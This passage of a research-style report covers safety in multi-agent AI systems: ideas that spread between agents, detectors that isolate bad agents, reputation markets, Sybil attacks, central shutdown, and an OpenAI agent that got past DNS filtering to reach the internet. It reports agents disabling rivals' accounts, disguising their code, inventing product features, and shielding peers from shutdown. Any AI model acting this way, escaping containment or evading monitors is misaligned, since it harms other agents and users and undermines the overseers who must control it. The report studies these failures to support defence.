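| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Agents that almost never start harmful work may therefore continue it fairly often, so tests on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how far a fault could spread. But the experiment probably overstates the danger of a message from another agent. The researchers inserted the unfinished work as the model's own recent history, which may influence it more than another agent's message would. They also ran each scenario only once per condition and didn't test whether the agents would pass the behaviour on.

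*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated transmission. The researchers designed messages that persuaded an agent to adopt an idea or action and pass it on. Pairs of agents met briefly, and the researchers wiped their memories between meetings, so a message could survive only in an agent's files. An agent infected the next one 55% of the time when it saved the message in the file that supplies its standing instructions, and 17% of the time when it used an ordinary file. By the epidemic formula, the message would keep spreading if each infected agent met more than about two others in the first case, or six in the second.

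A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them, even when the researchers tried to evolve messages that could overcome the warning. Many warned agents also persuaded infected ones to delete the message. This is encouraging for mutual monitoring because the infected agents were repaired without being isolated.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Text messages failed to spread in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

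### Tests of detection and isolation

Researchers have built several systems that find and isolate bad agents, mostly in small groups that answer questions together. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) gives each agent a detector that scores its neighbours' messages. After each round of debate, the agent ranks its neighbours and ignores the lowest-ranked. It found nearly all malicious agents within two rounds, and recovered about 80% of the group's accuracy after one round of removals and 95% after two.

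If agents always cut off their lowest-ranked neighbour, they will cut off a healthy one whenever all their neighbours are healthy. An absolute threshold avoids this. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) removes an agent if a checker has flagged more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every malicious agent tested and removed no healthy ones when there was no attack. But an agent that misbehaved in 16 of every 20 messages would stay.

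*DART* (2026) shows the effect of this weakness in a group of 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The malicious agents behaved well for the first 30 rounds to build trust. Two of them then mixed honest work with their attacks, which lowered their average suspicion scores, and the system took longer to quarantine them.

Agents can sometimes catch each other even when both are compromised. Fan and Li (2025), in *PeerGuard*, secretly instructed agents to answer "C" to any multiple-choice question containing the letters "cf". Each agent then checked whether the other's reasoning supported its answer. With GPT-4o and Llama 3, the pairs detected 75% to 96% of the manipulated answers, including when both agents had the secret instruction. The method works because the instruction changes the answer without supplying a good reason for it, so an agent with consistent reasons for a harmful action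 would be harder to catch.

Several of these systems still rely partly on central control. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a single trained detector reads the whole graph of agents and messages and decides which agents to isolate. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) adjusts how much agents trust one another, but the system's owner sets the trust levels by testing each agent on questions with known answers. An agent that gets 80% right receives a trust weight of 0.64, the square of its score. Nobody has known answers for most of a working agent's actions.

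### Whether agents police one another

The detectors in these tests work because researchers built and installed them. An ordinary agent would have to notice the problem without a prompt and then decide to report it.

Newer models are better at noticing when another agent is lying. Anthropic gave an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any scout might be unreliable. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%.

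Noticing wrongdoing does little good if the group ignores the agent that noticed it. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. An agent with the only evidence of another's wrongdoing is in a similar position, because it must speak up against an apparent consensus and be believed.

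Agents sometimes warn others of a threat. When Papadopoulos and colleagues put a self-spreading message in Claude Sonnet 4.6's instructions, the model deleted the message and warned the next agent. But Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In experiments, some models have also protected a peer when asked to report it or shut it down.

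### False accusations and retaliation

Agents can also be too quick to treat one another as enemies. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. It ran this four-hour test 120 times per model. Copies of every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

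An agent that can isolate a faulty neighbour can also lock out a rival. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or without a settlement. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview often locked out other agents before agreeing to a truce, so the more capable models weren't always more restrained. The agents' contradictory instructions made conflict likely, but such instructions are plausible in a company where several teams send agents to work on the same code.

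Corrupted agents can also turn the immune system against healthy ones. In a team of six coding agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues seeded one with an ideology of AI supremacy. Agents that adopted the ideology called one holdout a "Hostile Artifact" and planned to lock it out of the code. Suppose two reports out of three are enough to isolate an agent, and corrupted agents always report healthy ones. If a random 10% of the example fleet is corrupted, the corrupted agents can isolate about 250 of the 9,000 healthy ones, and if half the fleet is corrupted, they can isolate half of the healthy ones.

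System designers may choose to accept some false accusations. *PropGuard* (2026) tells its AI inspector that missing a compromised agent is worse than including a healthy one. This is reasonable when the inspector is only choosing which agents to investigate, but less reasonable if every agent it names loses access. *SAIGuard* (2026) argues that isolating agents makes the system less useful. It instead simulates what each message would do, so that it can intervene on the risky ones before they take effect.

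Better evidence would protect healthy agents from false accusations. Laws and Lazou (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, study agents with separate operators, where nobody sees the whole task. One malicious agent could make every task fail or increase the computing used up to 7.7 times. They propose a cryptographic record of each action that no participant can later deny, which an auditor would use to work out who misbehaved. Such a record should expose an agent that disguises its code as a rival's, but it would not settle whether an agent that locked out another agent had good reason to.

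### Separate watchers

Many of these problems arise because the watchers are also participants. They run the same model as the agents they watch, work toward the same goal and have accounts that those agents can attack. Anderson argues that monitors should always run a different model, ideally from a different family. Their incentives should differ too. For example, a watcher that gains nothing when the software build succeeds has less reason to excuse an agent that cheats to finish it.

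A suspect agent would find it harder to retaliate against a separate watcher that doesn't share its workspace. The watcher could still make the same errors as the suspect, as models from different developers often do, and Anderson considers it an open question whether misaligned ideas can spread from agents to their monitors. Separate watchers also lack the main advantage of neighbours, who see the suspect's requests in the course of their own work.

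An operator could combine the two by letting neighbours report problems and having a separate watcher confirm each report before ordinary software isolates the agent. Suppose a report from any one of three neighbours triggers this check, and the watcher confirms 90% of true reports and 1% of false ones. The software would then isolate 88% of faulty agents and about three healthy ones a day. Requiring two neighbours to agree, instead of using a watcher, would isolate about as many healthy agents but only 78% of faulty ones. As with a monitor's second check, the advantage shrinks if the watcher makes the same mistakes as the neighbours.

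## Identity, reputation and markets for agents with different owners

Suppose a clinic's agent hires a translation agent from an unfamiliar company, and the translator secretly copies the patients' records. The clinic can stop sending the translator work, but it can't read the translator's logs or suspend its credentials. A central monitor couldn't do so either, because nobody has access to both companies' agents. In the federated and open settings that Reid and colleagues describe, safety has to come partly from rules that give the agents' owners a reason to behave well.

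*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, offers the most detailed proposal for such rules. Agents would deal with one another inside a controlled market, where misconduct means losing money and future business.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues argue for the patchwork hypothesis about artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which specialised agents reach human-level ability only by passing work to one another. In their example, one agent takes on a financial analysis and delegates the parts. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none could have produced alone.

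Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. Frontier models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, which creates demand for software that finds and coordinates them. The combined system might gain general ability slowly, or suddenly when someone releases a better coordinating agent. Since no developer would have set out to build this system, it might go untested or even unnoticed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many subjects.

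The hypothesis also assumes that single agents have large gaps in their abilities, and some of the evidence for this quickly became outdated. The paper says that most models can't complete software tasks that take a person three hours. By May 2026, METR put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If one model can do nearly everything, fewer tasks need a patchwork of agents, although cheaper specialists could still get much of the work. The market rules would be useful even if the hypothesis is wrong, because agents with different owners can harm one another long before they reach general intelligence.

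### A gated economy with four layers

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Rules and prices for dealings between agents | Verified identities, deposits, charges, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Minimum standards for entry | Resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a sandbox for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Detection of harm that the rules did not anticipate | Live risk tracking, simulated attacks, independent human overseers |
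| Regulation | Authority from outside the market | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

The market would be separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. A completely sealed market would be safest but of little use, so Tomašev and colleagues favour one that monitors and controls every way in and out. They concede that agents could produce more outputs than people can check.

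They expect the four layers to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. If each layer independently missed 10% of harmful acts, one in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the layers shared a tenth of their failures, about one in 100 would get through, according to the common-cause formula for overseers. The market's directory of identities is a likely common cause, since permissions, deposits and reputations all depend on it.

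### One transaction, step by step

Under this design, the clinic would hire the translator as follows.

1. **Identity.** The translator's owner proves its legal identity and registers a cryptographic key for the agent in the market's directory. Any agents that the translator creates need the same link to the owner.
2. **Role.** The owner registers the agent as a translator, and the market's software gives it only the tools and data that translators need.
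3. **Deposit.** Because medical records are sensitive, the translator must pay a deposit into an escrow account before it can accept the task.
4. **Contract.** A smart contract records the price and the limits, such as how much computing the translator may use and which data it may not access.
5. **Judgment.** Simple software can check a deadline but not the quality of a translation, so an AI judge compares the result with the contract and returns a pass or a fail.
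6. **Payment or forfeit.** After a pass, the contract pays the translator and returns the deposit. After a fail, it withholds payment and alerts an overseer. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the deposit goes to the clinic or to an insurance pool.
7. **Reputation.** The market adds the outcome to the translator's record, which other agents consult before hiring it. After a serious breach, the market can also revoke the translator's identity and flag its past transactions for investigation.

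### How large the deposit must be

A translator that delivers good work and also sells the records would pass the judge, so the market needs another way to detect the sale, such as tamper-resistant logs. As with the governance graph's fines, the deposit multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from misconduct. If selling the records earns $100, the deposit must exceed $500 when the market detects 20% of such sales, and $2,000 when it detects only 5%.

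This condition compares the deposit with the culprit's gain, but the victim's loss may be far larger. A clinic that has to notify thousands of patients could lose much more than $500. Tomašev and colleagues therefore add legal liability and insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents.

Deposits are also a burden on honest owners. A company whose agents translate 1,000 documents at once would have to lock up more than $500,000, which favours large companies over small ones. Mistaken forfeits make this worse. If the overseer sometimes takes an honest agent's deposit, the condition becomes

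(chance of detection − chance of wrongful forfeit) × deposit > gain from misconduct

If honest agents wrongly forfeit their deposits in 1% of tasks, the deposit must exceed $526, and an honest agent loses about $5 per task on average. At 10%, the deposit must exceed $1,000 and the average loss rises to $100 per task, so few honest owners would stay in the market.

It is unclear how often AI judges would make such mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly, but report no error rates. Goel and colleagues found that language models grade similar models too generously, so a translator might be judged more leniently if it ran on a model like the judge's. Models can also be too trusting when they have only a seller's word to go on. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to choose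 between an honest product listing and one that added invented features to the same product. Every model chose the dishonest listing about 80% of the time or more. A judge that can't check an agent's claims independently is in much the same position as these models.

### Reputation when an owner can start again

An established agent that gets caught loses future customers as well as its deposit, so a good reputation can partly replace a deposit. However, the owner may be able to abandon the agent's identity and register a new one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this choice mathematically. In simplified form, and leaving out any deposit, misconduct pays if

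gain > value of the old identity − value of a new identity + cost of switching

Suppose the old identity would bring the owner $1,000 in future profit, a new one would bring $900, and switching costs $10. Misconduct is then profitable if it earns more than $110. If the owner could never return to the market, misconduct would have to earn more than $1,000 to be profitable.

A good reputation can give an agent more to gain from misconduct, because customers trust it with more valuable work. Gatta and colleagues therefore distinguish how good a reputation is from how much evidence supports it. If customers require a long record before they offer large contracts, a new identity is worth less and misconduct is less attractive, but honest newcomers also struggle to find work.

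### Charges and circuit breakers

Some actions break no contract but harm agents outside the transaction. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates makes other agents' searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose a charge equal to the harm (a Pigouvian tax). The charge would be high for text that is 95% redundant and low for new, verifiable information. If a duplicate adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each of 10,000 later searches, the charge should be $1. Calculating the harm is harder in practice because duplicates are sometimes useful.

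Another option is a tiny tax on every exchange between agents to discourage spam. At a tenth of a cent per message, sending ten offers would cost an agent one cent, while sending a million would cost $1,000.

Prices may adjust too slowly to a sudden chain reaction. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which thousands of customers' agents all switch to the cheapest insurer. That insurer raises its price as demand surges, so the agents all switch again. Automated trading contributed to a similar spiral in the 2010 Flash Crash, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares.

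A market circuit breaker is software that slows or stops trading when activity passes a limit. Possible triggers include a jump in the number of transactions or one group taking over a shared resource. The breaker might first raise fees or set a speed limit for the agents involved, and as a last resort pause all non-essential activity. People would then investigate, and trading would resume once they had contained any problem.

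Agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend limits that change and remain secret. But secrecy also makes it harder for an owner to challenge an unfair suspension. An owner could get around even a secret limit by dividing its activity among many agents. If each agent can make 1,000 offers an hour before the breaker reacts, ten agents can make 10,000.

### One owner with many identities

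In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. John Douceur showed in 2002 that a system can't reliably prevent this without a logically centralised authority that vouches for identities. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), the only exceptions require unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. For example, a market could require every agent to solve a puzzle that occupies an ordinary computer for a minute. An owner with ten computers could still pass as ten agents, and could do it with one computer if the agents didn't all have to solve the puzzle at the same time.

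Sybil attacks, in which one attacker registers many identities, undermine voting. Under the Byzantine bound, seven honest voters can tolerate at most three faulty ones, so if anyone can join, an attacker can exceed the limit by registering a fourth faulty voter.

Fake agents also undermine reputation, because an owner can use them as customers who praise its real agent. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no symmetric reputation system can prevent this. A symmetric system calculates scores only from the pattern of ratings, so an attacker could copy the whole network with fake agents and give one of them the same score as the most trusted real agent. Some asymmetric systems, which can start from agents the user already trusts, resist this attack. However, an agent with no trusted contacts in a new market can't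 use this approach.

Proof-of-personhood schemes limit each human to one identity, for example by checking biometric data. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that this doesn't work for agents, which owners can copy at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. It makes more sense to count owners. Running many agents may be legitimate, but it shouldn't give the owner a vote for each one. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person.

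*Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes to tie every agent to a verified legal entity, which would make each extra identity more expensive, though an owner could still set up several companies. Requiring a deposit for each identity would also raise the cost, but if the market returned deposits after each task, an owner could reuse one deposit for several identities in turn. *Identity Amortization* (2026) studies how much an extra identity really costs when a market admits agents based on their resources.

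#### The directory is central

Tomašev and colleagues avoid the Sybil problem by giving the market a central directory. They acknowledge that the market needs some central enforcement and that powerful people or a patchwork AGI itself might take it over. Whoever controlled the directory could admit fake agents, expel competitors or disable the penalties.

A "logically centralised" directory can be spread across several computers or companies. For example, ten organisations could run it together and approve registrations by the same seven-vote quorum as the ten overseers, as long as they had a fixed way of choosing who belonged to the group.

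Persuading everyone to use one directory may be harder. *Clear Human Web* (2026) notes that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by checking government-issued identity numbers. But few institutions have the trust of users worldwide, and many people would refuse to hand over such sensitive information.

### Whether penalties change an agent's behaviour

The deterrence formulas assume that whoever chooses the action cares about losing money. An owner probably does, but an agent may not connect a penalty with what it did earlier.

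Yang and colleagues simulated a marketplace where 30 language-model merchants wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, between 63% and 80% of the features that merchants added were invented, even though they were instructed to be honest. The platform couldn't check whether the listings were true. It received only customers' complaints, some of them mistaken, and lowered a merchant's rating when complaints rose above the normal level.

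Lower ratings and sales had almost no effect on the share of invented features in the merchants' claims. That share fell sharply only when, after a rating drop, software also sent the merchant a short note telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, the share fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note sent at the same moments made almost no difference.

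Yang and colleagues attribute the result to self-interest, because merchants whose ratings never fell continued to lie. But the models may just have followed the hint in the note. Either way, the note has to be part of the merchant's own software, which in a real market belongs to another company. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better without the note.

The penalty still protected buyers, because merchants with low ratings sold less. Honest merchants kept all their sales, since the platform ignored the normal level of mistaken complaints. Penalties without this allowance reduced honest merchants' sales by 4% to 11%.

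Other experiments also suggest that agents respond to punishment differently from people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players chose how many tokens to contribute to a group. When players could punish one another, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, but language-model agents' contributions fell slightly. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated, while agents with reasoning training joined the group without it and exploited it. But fines did reduce collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, so agents don't always ignore penalties.

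Owners may respond to lost deposits even if their agents don't. A company that keeps losing deposits can rewrite its agent's instructions, switch to another model or withdraw the agent. This is slower than an agent correcting itself, and it works only if the market can make a real owner pay. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists owners who deny responsibility for their agents as one of its threats.

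### When the safer agent costs more

Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may have to charge more than a careless one. If a careful translation agent charges $1.00 per page and a careless one charges $0.90, customers who can't tell them apart will choose the cheaper one and may drive the careful one out of business.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. These should work when poor safety would hurt the customer, but customers have less reason to pay extra when the harm would fall on others, such as patients whose records leak.

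A charge for harm could correct the price. If the careless translator causes $50 of harm on 1% of pages, charging for all of it would raise its cost by $0.50, to $1.40 per page. But if the market could trace only a tenth of the harm to the translator, its cost would rise only to $0.95, and it would still be cheaper. The market could instead refuse entry to agents without the checks, but customers might then buy from a cheaper market elsewhere. These effects are predictions from economic theory, and the paper doesn't measure them.

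### What exists in late 2026

Software let agents pay one another before they had reliable ways to decide whom to trust. According to Gatta and colleagues, the x402 system has let programs pay for online services automatically since May 2025. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, followed with public registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of their work. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a customer's payment until an evaluator releases or refunds it.

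Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
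| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, so someone could buy a good reputation without earning it. The researchers may have flagged some honest reviewers by mistake, but manipulation is cheap whether or not those flags were right. The registry for independent checks, which might have provided better evidence, was not yet running.

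An agent's reputation can be unreliable even when its owner is verified, because the owner can replace the model and keep the old ratings. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity also include its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour.

Payment companies avoid some of these problems by serving customers whom banks have already identified. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things for them, and both the shop and the bank can see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe offer similar services. These services can link a payment to a cardholder, but that link doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

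On the wider web, the Web Bot Auth standard lets agents sign their requests so that websites can identify them. MIT's Project NANDA is developing a shared registry, run by many institutions, that will include measures such as accuracy and the number of incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents could collude to manipulate these measures, because the measures come from agents' reports about one another.

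In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still considered most identity registries and reputation systems for open environments immature. No infrastructure existed to monitor whole populations of agents in those environments, and no institution was clearly responsible for making different vendors' identity systems work together. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and nobody can require them to find one.

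## Which safety functions stay central

A company that owns its whole fleet of agents can stop all of them, which nobody can do in an open environment. The company would probably lose more than it gained by dividing control of a few safety functions: stopping the fleet in an emergency, revoking credentials, correcting a flaw that all the agents share, and taking legal responsibility for what the agents do.

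### Stopping a whole fleet

Suppose an operator learns that a popular software package contains hidden instructions that make agents leak passwords. Any of the example fleet's 10,000 agents may have installed it, so the operator decides to stop them all. Local guards are poorly suited to this because each reacts to its own agent's behaviour, and most of the agents haven't done anything wrong yet. If the agents warned one another instead, with every warned agent telling one new agent each minute, the warning would take 14 minutes to reach the whole fleet, and compromised agents might not pass it on.

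A central stop would work roughly as follows.

1. The operator blocks new starts, so that stopped agents don't restart automatically and running agents can't launch replacements.
2. The operator sends a stop signal to every agent's harness. A model may ignore an instruction to stop, but it can't act once the harness ends the loop.
3. Each harness cancels waiting actions and ends running commands, after completing or undoing any step that would leave data half-changed.
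4. Each harness passes the signal to any sub-agents that its agent started.
5. The operator revokes the agents' credentials, so that an agent the signal missed can't use its tools.
6. The operator compares the programs still running with a list of all its agents.

The fourth step is easy to get wrong. If an agent starts five sub-agents and each of those starts five more, there are 31 agents. Killing only the first leaves 30 orphans, which Reid and colleagues warn can keep running without anyone seeing or governing them. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which every agent that stops also sends a stop signal to the agents it started.

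Some signals will still get lost. If the whole fleet consists of groups of 31 and each signal from an agent to a sub-agent has a 99% chance of arriving, about 177 of the 10,000 agents will keep running even when the operator reaches every top-level agent. Reid and colleagues therefore also recommend time-limited lifespans, so that orphans shut themselves down. With a one-hour limit, all 177 would stop within an hour if sub-agents inherit the deadline of the agent that started them. If each new sub-agent got a fresh hour, an orphan could start another one just before its time ran out, and the chain might never end. Caps on the number of sub-agents and on their use of computing power limit the damage in the meantime.

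The last step requires a complete list of agents, which few organisations have. IBM's *What is AI Agent Sprawl?* reports that only 18% keep a current and complete inventory, though IBM sells software for managing agents and benefits if the problem looks serious. Even a company that knows what it wants to stop can miss something, as OpenAI did in July when it overlooked one version of its research model for several days.

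The case for a central stop would be weaker if local isolation contained nearly every fault, or if false alarms were too disruptive. A one-hour stop loses the example fleet 10,000 agent-hours, so one false alarm a week would take about 0.6% of the fleet's time. That loss is modest unless the stops themselves do damage.

The stop has to be central only in that it must reach the whole fleet, and several people can each hold the power to trigger it. As with overseers who can each block an action, this would catch more emergencies but cause more false stops. An operator could let any one of three people stop the fleet but require two to restart it.

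A central operator can control only its own systems. A marketplace can cut off an agent but can't stop the program on its owner's computer, and Reid and colleagues note that no organisation can unilaterally reverse a completed deal with another. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. An operator's stop signal would not reach a copy on someone else's computer.

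### Permissions that expire

An operator can revoke a credential by telling every tool to refuse it, but a tool that doesn't receive the message will keep accepting it. Short-lived permissions avoid this problem. A central issuer gives each agent a permission that lasts five minutes, and the agent must renew it to keep working. To revoke it, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The agent can then act for at most five more minutes, even if none of its tools receive a revocation message. If the issuer goes down, no agent can renew its permission, so all the agents stop within five minutes.

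The table gives results for other periods, assuming that the example fleet's permissions expire at evenly spread times, agents renew at the last moment, and a revoked agent takes one action every five seconds.

| Permission lasts | Most actions after revocation | Renewals per second | Agent-hours lost in a 20-minute issuer outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 333 | 3,300 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 33 | 2,900 |
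| 1 hour | 720 | 3 | 560 |
| 24 hours | 17,280 | 0.1 | 23 |

A shorter period gives a revoked agent less time to do harm, but it puts more load on the issuer and makes the fleet more sensitive to outages. Suppose that each month the issuer has one 20-minute outage and the operator revokes ten agents. Lengthening the period from five minutes to an hour would save about 2,360 agent-hours of work, but it would give each revoked agent an average of 27.5 extra minutes, or 275 minutes for all ten. The longer period is worthwhile only if a minute of activity by a revoked agent does less damage than losing about 8.6 agent-hours of work.

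The operator can set different periods for different permissions. A permission to move money could last 30 seconds, and a permission to read public documents could last a day. Agents can also renew a five-minute permission halfway through, so that they always have at least two and a half minutes left and a shorter outage doesn't stop any of them. This doubles the number of renewals.

Work that has already begun may continue after its permission expires. An agent might start a six-hour data export with a valid permission, and the export will continue unless the software checks the permission again. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend interrupting running tasks when a permission is revoked, instead of relying on a check at the start.

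Without a central issuer, each tool would need its own list of revoked agents, and an agent refused by one tool could try another. A central issuer would be the worse choice if outages and break-ins at the issuer did more harm than slow revocation. An intruder who controlled the issuer could give any agent any permission. Several servers could issue permissions jointly, with a quorum for each decision, but they would still have to agree on one list of revoked agents.

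### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs was looking for information about the author of a blog post, and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. The agent tested the chatbot with a question about the capital of France, got the correct answer, and sent it 18 more questions.

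A human reviewer acknowledged an alert about the run. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that the kill switch failed, which is fair for the automatic stop but not for the manual one. A month earlier, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) had reported a 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing a run. The delay was five times that long, although it isn't clear that this alert was severe enough for the limit to apply.

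OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The gap undermined the first assumption for other runs too, so their good behaviour so far wasn't a strong reason to let them continue. A guard attached to one run would have had no grounds to stop the rest. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

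OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has said it won't resume training the model involved.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new containment, which includes offline environments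 for training and evaluation.

Outside confirmation is incomplete. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found at OpenAI in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

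OpenAI had already made a similar stop after the July attack on Hugging Face, pausing research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined each workload separately before letting it resume, and acknowledged great cost and delay. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold after that.

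These stops show that a single authority can halt every run that relies on a doubtful safeguard and keep those runs halted while staff investigate. They are poor evidence that a central stop is fast. They also depended on OpenAI being willing to stop its own work, and OpenAI alone decided when to restart.

### Correcting a flaw that all the agents share

If a model has learned to treat a certain kind of data theft as a routine backup, every agent that runs the model has the same fault. The developer can retrain the model once, whereas each local guard would have to find the fault and work around it. If 100 teams each run 100 agents, and each team has a 90% chance of installing a correction within a week, then on average 1,000 agents would still have the fault at the end of that week. An operator that controls every installation could replace the model everywhere in an afternoon.

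Someone also has to distribute the fix. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could use a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, to run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. But they hadn't released a new version, so everyone who used the released version still had the flaw.

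Correcting agents one at a time can also fail because they share files. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, an experiment in which agents worked together on projects. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude model created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading. An operator with authority over the shared files could have deleted the file, or labelled it with who had made it and on what evidence.

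Central correction loses its advantage if the agents have different flaws, because no single update will fix them all. It could also do more harm than good if faulty updates were common, since they reach every agent as quickly as good ones. Testing each update on a small group first reduces this risk but leaves the original flaw in the other agents for longer.

### Someone who answers in law

An agent can't pay damages or go to prison, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. That case had one obvious defendant, but others may have several. If a translation agent leaks a clinic's records, the agent's owner might blame the company that built the software, which might blame the model's developer. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call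 this the problem of many hands.

*Law at the Speed of AI* calls the missing connection between an agent's action and a responsible person the "legal attribution gap". It proposes a registry that links every agent to a legal person, and software that checks the relevant legal rules each time an agent acts. The registry would be central, but each agent would need at least one responsible party, rather than one party being responsible for the whole population.

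The main objection is that the party held responsible may lack the power to prevent the harm. A clinic can't inspect the training of a model it rents, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between model developers, system providers and the organisations that use them. *Law at the Speed of AI* also warns that strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, could discourage companies from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A court could reduce these problems by letting the victim claim from one known party, which could then recover part of the money from the others.

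#### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

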